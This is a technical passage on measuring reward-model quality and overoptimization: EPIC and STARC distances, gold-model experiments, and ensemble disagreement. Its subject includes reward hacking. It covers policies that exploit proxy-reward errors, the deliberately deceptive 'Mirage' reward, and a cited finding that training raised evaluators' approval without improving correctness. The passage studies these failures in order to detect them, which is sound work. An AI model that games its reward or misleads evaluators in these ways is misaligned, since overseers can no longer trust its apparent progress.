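Gleave and colleagues tested this dependence in a simulated maze, where a point has to move around a wall to reach a goal. They compared the true reward with four learned rewards and with Mirage, a reward they designed to fool the measure. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. They then trained new policies on each reward and measured the policies' return under the true reward, where values closer to zero are better.

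| Reward | Distance, random movement | Distance, random and expert movement | True return of new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.19 |
| Learned from numerical rewards | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.47 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.57 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
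| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

For the learned rewards, a small distance from the true reward predicted a good policy, even in a second maze with the wall in a different place. The two rewards learned from demonstrations were far from the true one and produced poor new policies, although the policies trained alongside them had done well. McKinney and colleagues later found the same kind of failure when they trained new policies.

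Random movement rarely reached the remote spot, so Mirage looked better than every learned reward when compared on that data. Movement that mixed random and expert actions got around the wall and then strayed, which exposed the difference. But the researchers had hidden that difference themselves and knew it was there. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that, in practice, data often cover only a minority of the possible moves. A language model has so many possible responses that any sample will omit nearly all of them.

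The guarantee that comes with EPIC makes this dependence explicit. If R is the true reward, the regret of a policy that is optimal for the learned reward is at most

16 × K × ‖R‖ × D / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward. K is a number large enough that the optimal policies for the true and learned rewards each make every move at most K times as often as it appears in the coverage distribution. If either policy makes a move that the coverage distribution omits, no finite K exists and the guarantee no longer holds.

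The guarantee can be weak even with good coverage. Suppose the true reward is always 1 or −1 and γ is 0.9, so every policy's return lies between −10 and 10. With K = 10 and a distance of only 0.02, the bound on regret is 32, although regret cannot exceed 20. The bound still implies that regret approaches zero as the distance does, provided K stays fixed.

### What STARC adds

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) identifies two gaps in EPIC's guarantees. EPIC can assign a positive distance to reward functions that order all policies identically, because it counts differences in how reward is spread across an action's possible outcomes even when the expected reward is the same. Its regret bound is also relative to the size of the reward function instead of the range of returns policies can achieve. Losing 1 unit of return is serious if the best and worst policies differ by only 1.1,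 even if the individual rewards are huge.

STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances that remove both shaping and redistribution, rescale the results to a standard size, and then measure how far apart they are. One way to do the first step is to calculate

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where the expectation is over the states S′ that the action can lead to, and V is the return that some fixed reference policy would earn from a state. The result is how much better an action is than the reference policy's average behaviour. For a single prompt, it is the response's score minus the average score of the reference policy's responses.

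Skalse and colleagues prove that STARC distances have two properties, which they call soundness and completeness. Let J₁ be a policy's average return under the true reward and J₂ its average return under the learned reward. Consider any change from a policy π₁ to a policy π₂ that doesn't lower J₂. A distance d is sound if some constant U guarantees that

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d

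It is complete if, for some positive constant L, at least one such change loses at least L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d. Soundness means that a small distance ensures low worst-case regret, and completeness means that a large loss is possible whenever the distance is large. Any two distances with both properties differ by at most constant factors, so in this sense there is little room for a better one.

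The tutor example shows why the worst-case loss can be much larger than the loss from the response selected. Under the scores 1, 0, 2, a policy that gives hints and full solutions equally often has an average learned score of 1 and an average true reward of 1.5. A policy that always gives wrong answers also has a learned score of 1, but its true reward is 0. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore loses 1.5 of a possible 2 units of true reward without changing the learned score, even though the learned reward ranks the hint highest. The scores 0, 2, 1 also allow a worst-case loss of exactly 1.5. STARC measures this worst-case risk, which is the same for both sets of scores, while the actual loss depends on where the optimizer starts and stops.

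In an experiment with 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the STARC distance above correlated with regret at 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. The experiment measured regret only for optimal policies, so the result suggests that STARC is also useful outside the worst case. But the theory assumes finitely many states and actions, and estimates in larger environments can be poor. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it at about 0.90, when it should have been 0. The estimate for the exact opposite of the true reward was 1.71. The estimates put five reward functions in the expected order, but an error of that size makes them useless for bounding regret.

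### Ranking whole runs of behaviour

A simpler measure asks only whether two reward functions rank behaviour in the same order. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, call it the trajectory alignment coefficient, a trajectory being one complete run of behaviour. For each pair of trajectories, the tester checks which one has the higher return under each reward function. The coefficient is

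(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

where P is the number of pairs on which the two agree, Q the number on which they disagree, and X and Y the numbers of pairs tied under only one of them. It ranges from −1 to 1. The scores 0, 2, 1 order two of the tutor's three pairs correctly, for a coefficient of (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33. The scores 0, 1, 100 get a perfect 1 because the coefficient ignores the size of the differences.

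Comparing distributions of trajectories recovers some of this information. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a safe drive earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A car that crashes one time in ten earns 4 on average, so this reward function ranks it above a parked car. If a person would prefer the parked car, the penalty for crashing is too small.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* uses the coefficient to compare learned rewards with known ones in simulations of pandemic rules, insulin treatment and traffic. Each comparison ranked 500 trajectories under both functions. In one test, a language model wrote reward functions from a very detailed description of the true one. The average coefficient was 1.00 for one traffic objective, but only 0.21 for one insulin objective and −0.14 for one pandemic objective. If there were no ties, the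 language model's functions for the insulin and pandemic objectives ordered on average about 60% and 43% of trajectory pairs correctly.

The 500 trajectories came from policies at various stages of training on the true reward, so they may not include the behaviour a policy would learn from the flawed reward. A reward like Mirage could therefore score well on them.

The coefficient can also be used without a true reward if a person ranks the trajectories. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to adjust the eight weights of a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft. All of them could see how their reward scored pairs of landings that an expert had compared, and six also saw the coefficient. Policies trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five.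 The groups were small and the results varied widely, but the coefficient seems to have helped. Used this way, it measures agreement with a person. If there are no ties, it is ranking accuracy on another scale, so an accuracy of 70% becomes a coefficient of 0.4.

### Using distances when the true reward is missing

Developers who have no true reward can still use these measures to choose a learning method. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends distances for datasets that include true rewards, and *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) uses EPIC in this way to test predictions of an agent's progress towards goals described in text. A method that fails to recover a simple known reward from clean labels is unlikely to recover an unknown one from messy labels. Success is weaker evidence, because human labels may contain errors that the benchmark's program-generated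 labels do not.

Developers can also measure the distances between their reward models and group the ones that are close together. Gleave and colleagues suggest that larger groups are more likely to be correct, because several methods produced a similar result. They also suggest that inspecting one model in a group could provide some guarantees about the others.

The argument from size works only if the methods make independent errors. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten public reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The base model, the language model each reward model was built from, explained over a quarter of the variation in how much their rankings differed. One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data,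 but the one built from Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while the one built from Llama favored variations of "Freedom".

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, traced this difference to the base models. They trained new reward models on different base models with the same data and settings, and found that the difference was surprisingly durable. A large group may therefore show only that many developers started from the same base model.

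Reward models that agree with one another can also all be wrong. Suppose three of the tutoring company's models learned from hurried labellers who ranked the confident wrong answer first and the hint last. The first model scores the wrong answer, full solution and hint 2, 1, 0, the second scores them 20, 10, 0, and the third 7, 6, 5. All three are at distance 0 from one another and at distance 1, the maximum, from the company's true reward of 0, 1, 2. A fourth model, trained on mathematicians' labels, scores the same responses 0, 2, 1. It is 0.87 from the other three but only 0.5 from the true reward, so a developer who trusted the largest group of agreeing models would discard the best one.

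Inspection works better than counting in this case. Someone who notices that one of the three ranks the wrong answer highest has learned the same about the other two. More generally, EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, so if an inspected model is 0.6 from the true reward and a second model is 0.05 from the first, the second must be between 0.55 and 0.65 from the true reward. But an inspector without the true reward can't calculate the 0.6, and usually learns something less precise, such as that confident phrasing raises the score.

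The inference also holds only under the coverage distribution used to form the group. In the maze, a coverage distribution from random movement would have put Mirage in the same group as the true reward, at a distance of 0.017. An inspector who examined and approved the true reward would then have approved Mirage as well.

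## Experiments in which a second reward model plays the human

Measuring an exact distance between a learned reward function and the true one requires a true reward written as a program, which nobody can write for most language model tasks. Researchers who study overoptimization in language models therefore freeze an existing reward model, called the gold reward model, and treat its scores as the true reward. These scores may not match what people want, but they are correct by definition within the experiment, and the model can produce them for millions of responses at little expense.

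### How the design works

The starting policy generates pairs of responses, and the gold model scores both and marks the higher-scoring one as preferred. The researchers train proxy reward models on these labels, as a developer would on human choices. They then optimize a policy against one of the proxies, scoring its responses with both the proxy and the gold model throughout. The proxy learned only from the comparisons, not the gold scores, so the gap between the two models' scores shows how much of the apparent progress is real.

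A developer who works with human labels sees only the proxy's curve, because plotting a curve of human ratings would require people to rate a large sample of responses at every checkpoint. According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), nearly all earlier studies of overoptimization used synthetic settings because human evaluation is expensive and too slow to provide numerical scores during training.

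Researchers usually choose a gold model much larger than the proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the difference in size imitates the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a limited-capacity network to capture. A proxy as large as the gold model might copy it almost perfectly, leaving little difference between them to study.

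The design remains common. Shang and colleagues treated ArmoRM as the true reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses either a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters or the language model GPT-4.1 Nano as the gold model. Every 50 training steps, the researchers also measure how often the proxy and the gold model agree on pairs of the policy's current responses. This shows whether the proxy becomes less accurate as the policy changes, which a fixed test set cannot show.

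### The curves that Gao and colleagues fitted

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced this design. The gold model was the InstructGPT reward model with 6 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of which were kept for testing. The labels contained no noise, so the response with the higher gold score always won, even when the scores were almost equal.

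They optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. To describe the curves, they defined d as the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. For best-of-n sampling, the gain in gold reward followed

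R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for PPO it followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

In the best-of-n law, α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how quickly further optimization reduces that gain. The researchers fitted the two methods separately and found that both coefficients changed with the size of the proxy for best-of-n sampling, while for PPO a single α worked for every size and only β changed. The researchers doubt that the PPO law holds near the start of training, because it implies an infinitely steep rise at d = 0.

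If no responses tie, the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n, in nats when the logarithm is natural. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain d − 0.25d² is largest at d = 2, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 4 nats. Best-of-n sampling reaches 4 nats just below n = 148.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
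| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Increasing n from 148 to 60,000 takes about 400 times as many responses and loses a third of the gain. A developer who saw only the proxy reward would think the extra responses had helped.

The PPO curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. With α at 1 and β at 0.5, again for illustration, the peak is at d = 2.7, where the KL divergence is 7.4 nats. The gain falls back to zero at d = 7.4, where the divergence is about 55 nats.

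Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n law after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then tested it at n = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold reward well. This is better evidence for the law than a close fit to the earlier results, because they could not have adjusted the formula to suit the new ones.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so optimization did less damage. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size performed close to chance. Training once on four times as many comparisons substantially improved the gold reward, while training four times on the same comparisons made no difference to it.

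Penalizing KL divergence, a common way to control overoptimization, had about the same effect in their experiments as stopping early, because the policy earned the same gold reward at a given distance from its starting point with or without the penalty. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Replacing the reward model during training, another common method, looks more promising. If a developer divides the distance d into k equal rounds, collecting new labels and training a new reward model for each, the PPO law predicts an additional gain of βd log k. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, and it must fail when the rounds become very short.

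### Why the gold reward falls

Random error in the proxy is not enough to explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and the noise has a quarter of the true reward's variance. A response that scores 2 points above average then has an expected true reward 2 × 1/(1 + 0.25) = 1.6 points above average. Expected true reward rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it keeps rising however high the proxy score goes.

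Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extrapolation. If longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy may learn to reward length in general. Optimization then produces answers longer than any in that data, and the extra length is useless or harmful. They interpret noise as reducing α and extrapolation as producing most of β, which would explain why β shrinks as proxies become larger and more robust.

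Some errors in a proxy reward never cause the true reward to fall as optimization increases. For example, a proxy that adds the same constant to every true reward does not change which response best-of-n sampling selects. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses this example to argue that an imperfect proxy doesn't imply any one shape of curve. It also describes work by Khalaf and colleagues on methods that select among responses, in which the true reward can improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall immediately, or fall and then recover. The outcome depends on whether the errors favour the responses that optimization makes more common.

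### Why KL divergence cannot compare optimizers

PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimize. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare how strongly different methods optimize.

One reason is that a policy can change in ways that affect neither reward. Suppose the starting policy opens one answer in 20 with "Sure", and training makes it open every answer that way. This change alone adds log 20, or 3.0 nats, to the KL divergence, as much as best-of-53 sampling, even if it affects neither the proxy score nor the gold score. Best-of-n sampling changes the policy only by selecting for the proxy's score. PPO updates the policy repeatedly, with each update building on the last, and its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A small, targeted change can also have a large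 effect, so a low KL divergence does not guarantee safety.

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, compared training a policy with reweighting a fixed set of responses. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model using DPO on preferences derived from one reward model, and measured the gain with another. For the reweighting, they increased the weight of the high-scoring responses until the KL divergence matched the trained policy's. The trained policy gained 0.021 on average, about half the 0.042 from reweighting.

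In the example with α = 1 and β = 0.25, stopping at 4 nats would therefore be right for best-of-n sampling but could be wrong for any other method. Best-of-n and PPO looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward. PPO initially needed a larger rise in proxy reward to match best-of-n's gold reward, but its gold reward peaked higher.

### How much optimization the data can support

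Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but they did not find a simple law for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence that the developer allows, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit, so increasing either the amount of data or the allowed divergence from the starting policy doesn't help when the other is too small.

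They derive the law from a simplified model in which each response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a random fraction p of all responses is relevant, and the policy must choose one of them. The starting policy's choices are independent of the rewards, so their expected gold reward is the mean.

Raising the average of a normal distribution by Δ requires a KL divergence of at least Δ²/(2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation. Shifting the whole distribution upwards by Δ achieves this minimum. A policy that may diverge by K nats can therefore raise the average by at most σ√(2K), which is 2.8σ for 4 nats.

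The number of comparisons, M, limits the expected gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. Choosing any other response gains nothing on average, because the data contain no information about it. Even a policy that knew the exact reward of every compared response could do no better than pick the best of about 2pM random draws, which has an expected gain of at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

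Suppose 1% of responses are relevant to each prompt. The limit is then 3.3σ with 10,000 comparisons and 3.9σ with 100,000, so ten times as much data raises it by only a fifth. The extra data also justify only about 2.3 nats (log 10) of additional divergence. Aouad and colleagues prove that well-chosen comparisons can achieve the same rate of growth, even with random labelling errors.

The theory is better at explaining why gains level off than why they fall. In the proof that the limit is nearly attainable, the proxy is the best possible estimate of each reward given the comparisons. Optimizing such an estimate cannot reduce the expected true reward, but this guarantee does not extend to a trained neural network.

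To test the law, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons. They applied best-of-n sampling to 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward for each proxy. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

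But log M without the square root explained 99.0%. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √log M rises only from 2.5 to 3.6, and over such a narrow range log M is almost a linear function of it. The square root fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, but not for the smallest. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the benefit of more data diminishes roughly logarithmically, and weaker evidence for the square root.

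The researchers also used the gold model to find the best n, so a developer without one would struggle to reach these peaks in practice. They repeated the analysis with an idealized form of reinforcement learning that reweights existing responses, and got similar results. They did not train any policies or use human raters.

### Accuracy and regret among ten reward models

A gold model also lets researchers test whether ranking accuracy predicts regret. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* does this with ten reward models trained from the same Llama model on the same preference data, with a different share of the labels randomly flipped for each. Each model serves in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, which gives 90 pairs.

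They measure regret as the gain in gold reward from training on the proxy divided by the gain from training on the gold model. (The paper's description of the formula swaps the two policies.) If training on the proxy raises the gold reward by 1.5 and training on the gold model raises it by 2.0, the ratio is 0.75. A higher ratio means less regret, so a good accuracy measure should correlate positively with it.

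The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.753 for best-of-n sampling and 0.610 for PPO. The researchers suggest that best-of-n sampling is more predictable because it stays closer to the starting policy. With either method, the most accurate proxy did not always produce the best policy. It scored 0.633 for best-of-n sampling and 0.517 for PPO, on a scale where 1 means that it always produced the best policy and 0.5 means that it always produced the second best.

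These correlations may be higher than a developer should expect, because flipping different shares of the labels creates reward models of very different quality, which are easy to rank. Developers usually choose among candidates of similar accuracy, which are harder to rank.

The most useful comparisons for measuring accuracy depended on the optimizer. Accuracy best predicted regret for best-of-n sampling when the preferred responses came from the middle of the gold ranking and the rejected ones from lower down, and for PPO when the preferred responses came from the top and the rejected ones from the middle. PPO optimizes more aggressively, so the policy soon produces mostly good responses, and the proxy has to distinguish good ones from excellent ones. Rewriting the test prompts steadily weakened the prediction for PPO, while paraphrasing them had less effect for best-of-n sampling.

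If a proxy's only fault were independent, normally distributed noise, its accuracy would determine how much of any gain in proxy reward was real. For example, noise with the same variance as the true reward would give an accuracy of 75%, and half of the gain would be real. The experiment's results clearly departed from this relationship. The gold reward hardly fell as n grew when the gold model was trained on unflipped labels, but when the gold model was trained with 15% of the labels flipped, it fell noticeably for nearly every proxy, including some about as accurate as proxies in the first case. Whether an experiment finds overoptimization can therefore depend on the choice of gold model.

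### Errors that the gold model and the proxy share

If the gold model and the proxy make the same mistake, a policy that exploits it will appear to improve. Suppose both models give higher scores to a confident tone. A policy trained on the proxy will sound more confident, both scores will rise, and the researchers will see no overoptimization even if the answers have become worse.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their results might not transfer to real settings because reward models are substantially correlated. Their gold model and proxies were all built from GPT-3 models. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, all ten reward models and the policy started from the same Llama model. Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit biases from their base models. Aouad and colleagues reduced this problem by using a Llama-based gold model with proxies from the Qwen3 family,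 but models from different developers can still share errors that come from similar training text.

The gold model can also score unfamiliar responses wrongly. The InstructGPT reward model was trained on human judgments of ordinary responses, and nobody had checked it on responses like the best of 60,000. When its score falls on such responses, they may have become worse, or the gold model may be scoring good ones too low. Human ratings might peak earlier, later or not at all.

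Random label flips are also a poor imitation of human error. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time. Flipping 15% of the labels at random reduces this to 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 71%, and the difference between the two rewards in a Bradley–Terry model falls from 1.39 to 0.90. A still ranks first, and a reward model will learn this with enough data. But if labellers favour B because it is longer, B may rank first, and more labels will not correct this.

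The ten reward models in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* therefore differ mainly in how weakly they learned the same preferences. Aouad and colleagues' noisy labels have the same limitation. A third of the labels contradicted the gold ranking, but these errors were random, and more common when two responses had similar scores. The growth was still logarithmic despite this noise, but the experiment did not test labels with a consistent bias.

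### Checks against human raters

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) found a similar rise and fall with human labellers two years before Gao and colleagues' study. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, they used PPO to train policies to summarize Reddit posts, varying the KL penalty to control how strongly each policy optimized an early version of their reward model. Labellers compared the results with summaries written by people. Light optimization improved the summaries, but stronger optimization made them worse even as the reward model predicted further improvement. Eventually, its predictions were negatively correlated with the labellers' choices.

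This confirms the general shape for one reward model and one task. It doesn't confirm the two formulas, which Gao and colleagues fitted to gold scores, or show that the peak would have been in the same place with a gold model. The decline that Frick and colleagues found on coding prompts, which doesn't depend on a gold model, also supports the general shape.

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct comparison between simulated and human feedback. The researchers ran several training methods twice, once with simulated labels and judges and once with human ones. The simulated annotators were prompted language models, not a single reward model. The two rankings of methods had a Spearman correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 among only the models the researchers had trained themselves. A researcher who used the simulation to choose a training method would probably have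 chosen the right one.

Dubois and colleagues first simulated human feedback using GPT-4 with a single prompt. Its labels agreed with human annotators 65% of the time, almost as often as people agreed with one another (66%), but training on them gave qualitatively different results from training on human labels, especially for overoptimization. The simulation matched human feedback better when they used 13 simulated annotators, with different language models and prompts, and flipped a quarter of the labels at random. A gold model can therefore agree with people about as often as they agree with one another and still produce misleading overoptimization curves.

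Gao and colleagues found overoptimization with perfectly consistent labels, so label noise is not always necessary for overoptimization to occur. Their proxies may have been imperfect enough without noise because they were all smaller than the gold model, most of them much smaller.

Some experiments described as realistic still involve no people. For its "non-synthetic" test, *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* used a 7-billion-parameter reward model that reached 82.94% accuracy on held-out preferences. GPT-4o judged the quality of the PPO policy, which again rose and then fell. The test shows that this pattern doesn't depend on the gold model supplying the training labels, but GPT-4o may also share errors with the reward model.

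Choi and colleagues did use human ratings to test a formula. They took existing summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated, gave more weight to items with high proxy scores, and calculated how the average human rating changed. For small amounts of reweighting, they prove that the gain is approximately

A√KL + B × KL

This has the same form as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n law, with A in place of α and B in place of −β. A is √2 times the standard deviation of the human ratings times their correlation with the proxy. If the correlation is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1, A is 0.71, and a divergence of 0.1 nats raises the average rating by about 0.22, ignoring the B term.

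They estimated A and B from 30% of the items and predicted the gain on the rest. In one set of summaries, reweighting by 0.1 nats raised the average rating by 0.215, and the prediction was off by 0.017 on average. Leaving out B increased the error to 0.031. The formula is accurate for human ratings in this range, but their main tests stop at 0.1 nats. Best-of-2 sampling already reaches 0.19 nats, and the peak in the example with α = 1 and β = 0.25 is at 4 nats. The human data therefore support the first part of the curve, where the reward is still rising, but provide little evidence about where it will fall.

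### When the labels differ from what designers intend

Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their study is that it leaves out the difference between labels and human intent. The gold model's preferences are the objective in their experiment, so the labels cannot be wrong. Overoptimization against real human labels has an additional source, because labellers may choose a response that only appears to be what they want.

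This can make the worst result look like the best. Suppose the tutoring company uses a gold model trained on its hurried labels, which gives the highest score to the confident but wrong answer of 1/6. A proxy that closely matches the gold model will also score that answer highest, and the policy will learn to give it. A less accurate proxy might have led the policy to teach the wrong answer to fewer students. But the gold reward rises and never falls, so the experiment shows no overoptimization.

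Using people in place of the gold model helps only if their judgments are closer to the designers' intentions. Stiennon and colleagues gave labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat and monitored how often they agreed with the researchers. That agreement reached 77%, compared with 73% among the researchers. The falling curve in their study is therefore reasonable evidence that the summaries got worse by the designers' own standards. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the evaluators approved more of the outputs after training although hardly more of them were correct, so a curve based on their approval would have kept rising.

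## Disagreement among several reward models

A gold model reveals a proxy's errors only in experiments that treat the gold model as correct. Developers who work with human labels have no such reference, but they can train several reward models and look for responses on which the models disagree. This takes no extra labels and works on any response, including ones unlike any that people have rated. Developers hope they can trust a score when all the models agree on it.

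### Building an ensemble and measuring disagreement

An ensemble is a group of models that score the same responses. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), ensembles are the most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty. Some methods need only one model, such as one trained to predict a variance along with each score.

The members of an ensemble have to differ in some way. Often developers change only the random seed, which sets the order of the training examples and the starting values of the layer that outputs the score. They can also vary the data. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) randomly chose, separately for each member, whether each comparison counted twice or not at all in training. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) describes a design that takes less compute, with several scoring layers on top of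 one shared language model. Pretraining a separate language model for each member takes the most compute.

The usual measure of disagreement is the variance of the scores. If J models give a response the scores r₁ to r_J, with average r̄, the disagreement is

D = (1/J) × Σ (rⱼ − r̄)²

Suppose five models score a response 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6. The average is 2, and the disagreement is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 16) / 5 = 4.

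Disagreement between reward models is meaningful only if their scores are on a common scale. Bradley–Terry training leaves a constant undetermined for each prompt, so two models that rank every response identically can appear to disagree because one adds 3 to all its scores. To prevent this, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, added a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. The constant also cancels if the models are compared on the difference between two responses' scores for the same prompt. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) made this comparison with ten reward models trained independently on the same data from the same base model, and they still disagreed.

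### How error divides into a hidden part and a visible part

Let eⱼ be the error of model j on a response, meaning its score minus the response's true quality, with any constant for the prompt removed. Let ē be the error of the average score. Then for every response

average of eⱼ² = ē² + D

True quality is the same for all the models, so their errors are spread out as much as their scores. If the response that scored 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6 has a true quality of 1, the errors are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5. The average squared error is 5, which is the sum of the squared error of the average score, 1, and the disagreement, 4. If the true quality is 6, only the model that gave a 6 is right. The average squared error is then 20, and the squared error of the average score is 16, but the disagreement is still 4.

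Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how large the two parts are over many responses. Suppose each model's error has variance s², and the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ. The variance of the average error has J terms of s² and J(J − 1) terms of ρs², all divided by J². This gives

variance of the average's error = s² × (1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J)

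The rest of s² appears as disagreement:

expected disagreement = s² × (J − 1)(1 − ρ)/J

With five models and a correlation of 0.6, averaging leaves 0.2 + 0.48 = 0.68 of the original variance, and only the other 0.32 appears as disagreement. The average is as accurate as an average of about 1.5 independent models, calculated as J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ). The table gives the same quantities for other correlations, with s² = 1.

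| Correlation of errors | Variance that survives averaging | Expected disagreement | Equivalent number of independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 2.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.1 |

When models are equally good, the ensemble whose models disagree least therefore has the least reliable average. Adding more models doesn't help much. At a correlation of 0.6, even an unlimited number of models would only reduce the variance that remains after averaging from 0.68 to 0.60.

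Five reward models whose errors have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 produce a disagreement of 0.08, and so do five whose errors are independent and have a variance of 0.1. The average's error has a variance of 0.92 in the first case and 0.02 in the second. A developer who measures only the disagreement cannot tell these cases apart.

### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that the error of the models' average score can't be determined from the scores, even with more scores or a cleverer statistic. Each score is the response's true quality plus a constant for the prompt plus the model's error. Suppose we add to the true quality any function h of the response that averages zero over the responses to a prompt, and subtract h from every model's error. The two changes cancel, so every score stays the same, as does anything calculated from the scores,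 including their average, their variance and the correlations between models. But the error of the average has changed by −h.

In the homework tutor example, suppose all five of the company's reward models score the confident wrong answer 2, the full solution 1 and the hint 0. If the company's true rewards are also 2, 1 and 0, the models make no errors. If the true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, every model is off by 2, 0 and −2, and h is −2, 0 and 2. The disagreement is zero in both cases because the models all give the same scores.

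To tell the two cases apart, the developer needs either an anchor, which is a measure of quality from outside the ensemble, or an assumption about how the errors arise. Afrin and Shihab discuss CARE, a method that relies on assumptions to estimate the influences that several judges share from the judges' scores alone. Its estimates are reliable only to the extent that its assumptions about those influences are correct.

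Once the scores are on a common scale, however, large disagreement proves that at least some of the models are wrong, because the average squared error of the members is never smaller than D.

### Early experiments with ensembles

Gleave and Irving tested whether disagreement is correlated with error in language reward models. They trained a reward model on a full set of human comparisons between summaries and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They then trained an ensemble on labels sampled from those probabilities, so they could calculate its error on every comparison. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variation in error. They suspected that the members were too alike because they all started from the same pretrained language model.

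An ensemble can make a better reward than a single model even if its disagreement predicts error poorly. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a gold model with 7 billion parameters and ensembles of five proxies that differed only in their seeds. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. For example, if one response scores 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and another scores 1.5 from all five models, the first has the higher average, 2 to 1.5. The second has the higher lowest score, 1.5 to 1. It also has the higher penalized average if the multiple is 0.5, because the first response then gets 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 0 and the second stays at 1.5.

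When a quarter of the labels were flipped at random, best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500 overoptimized the plain average but not the two cautious rules. All three ended with up to about 75% more gold reward than a single proxy did on average, or up to about 30% more with noise-free labels. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it entirely. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the final gold reward.

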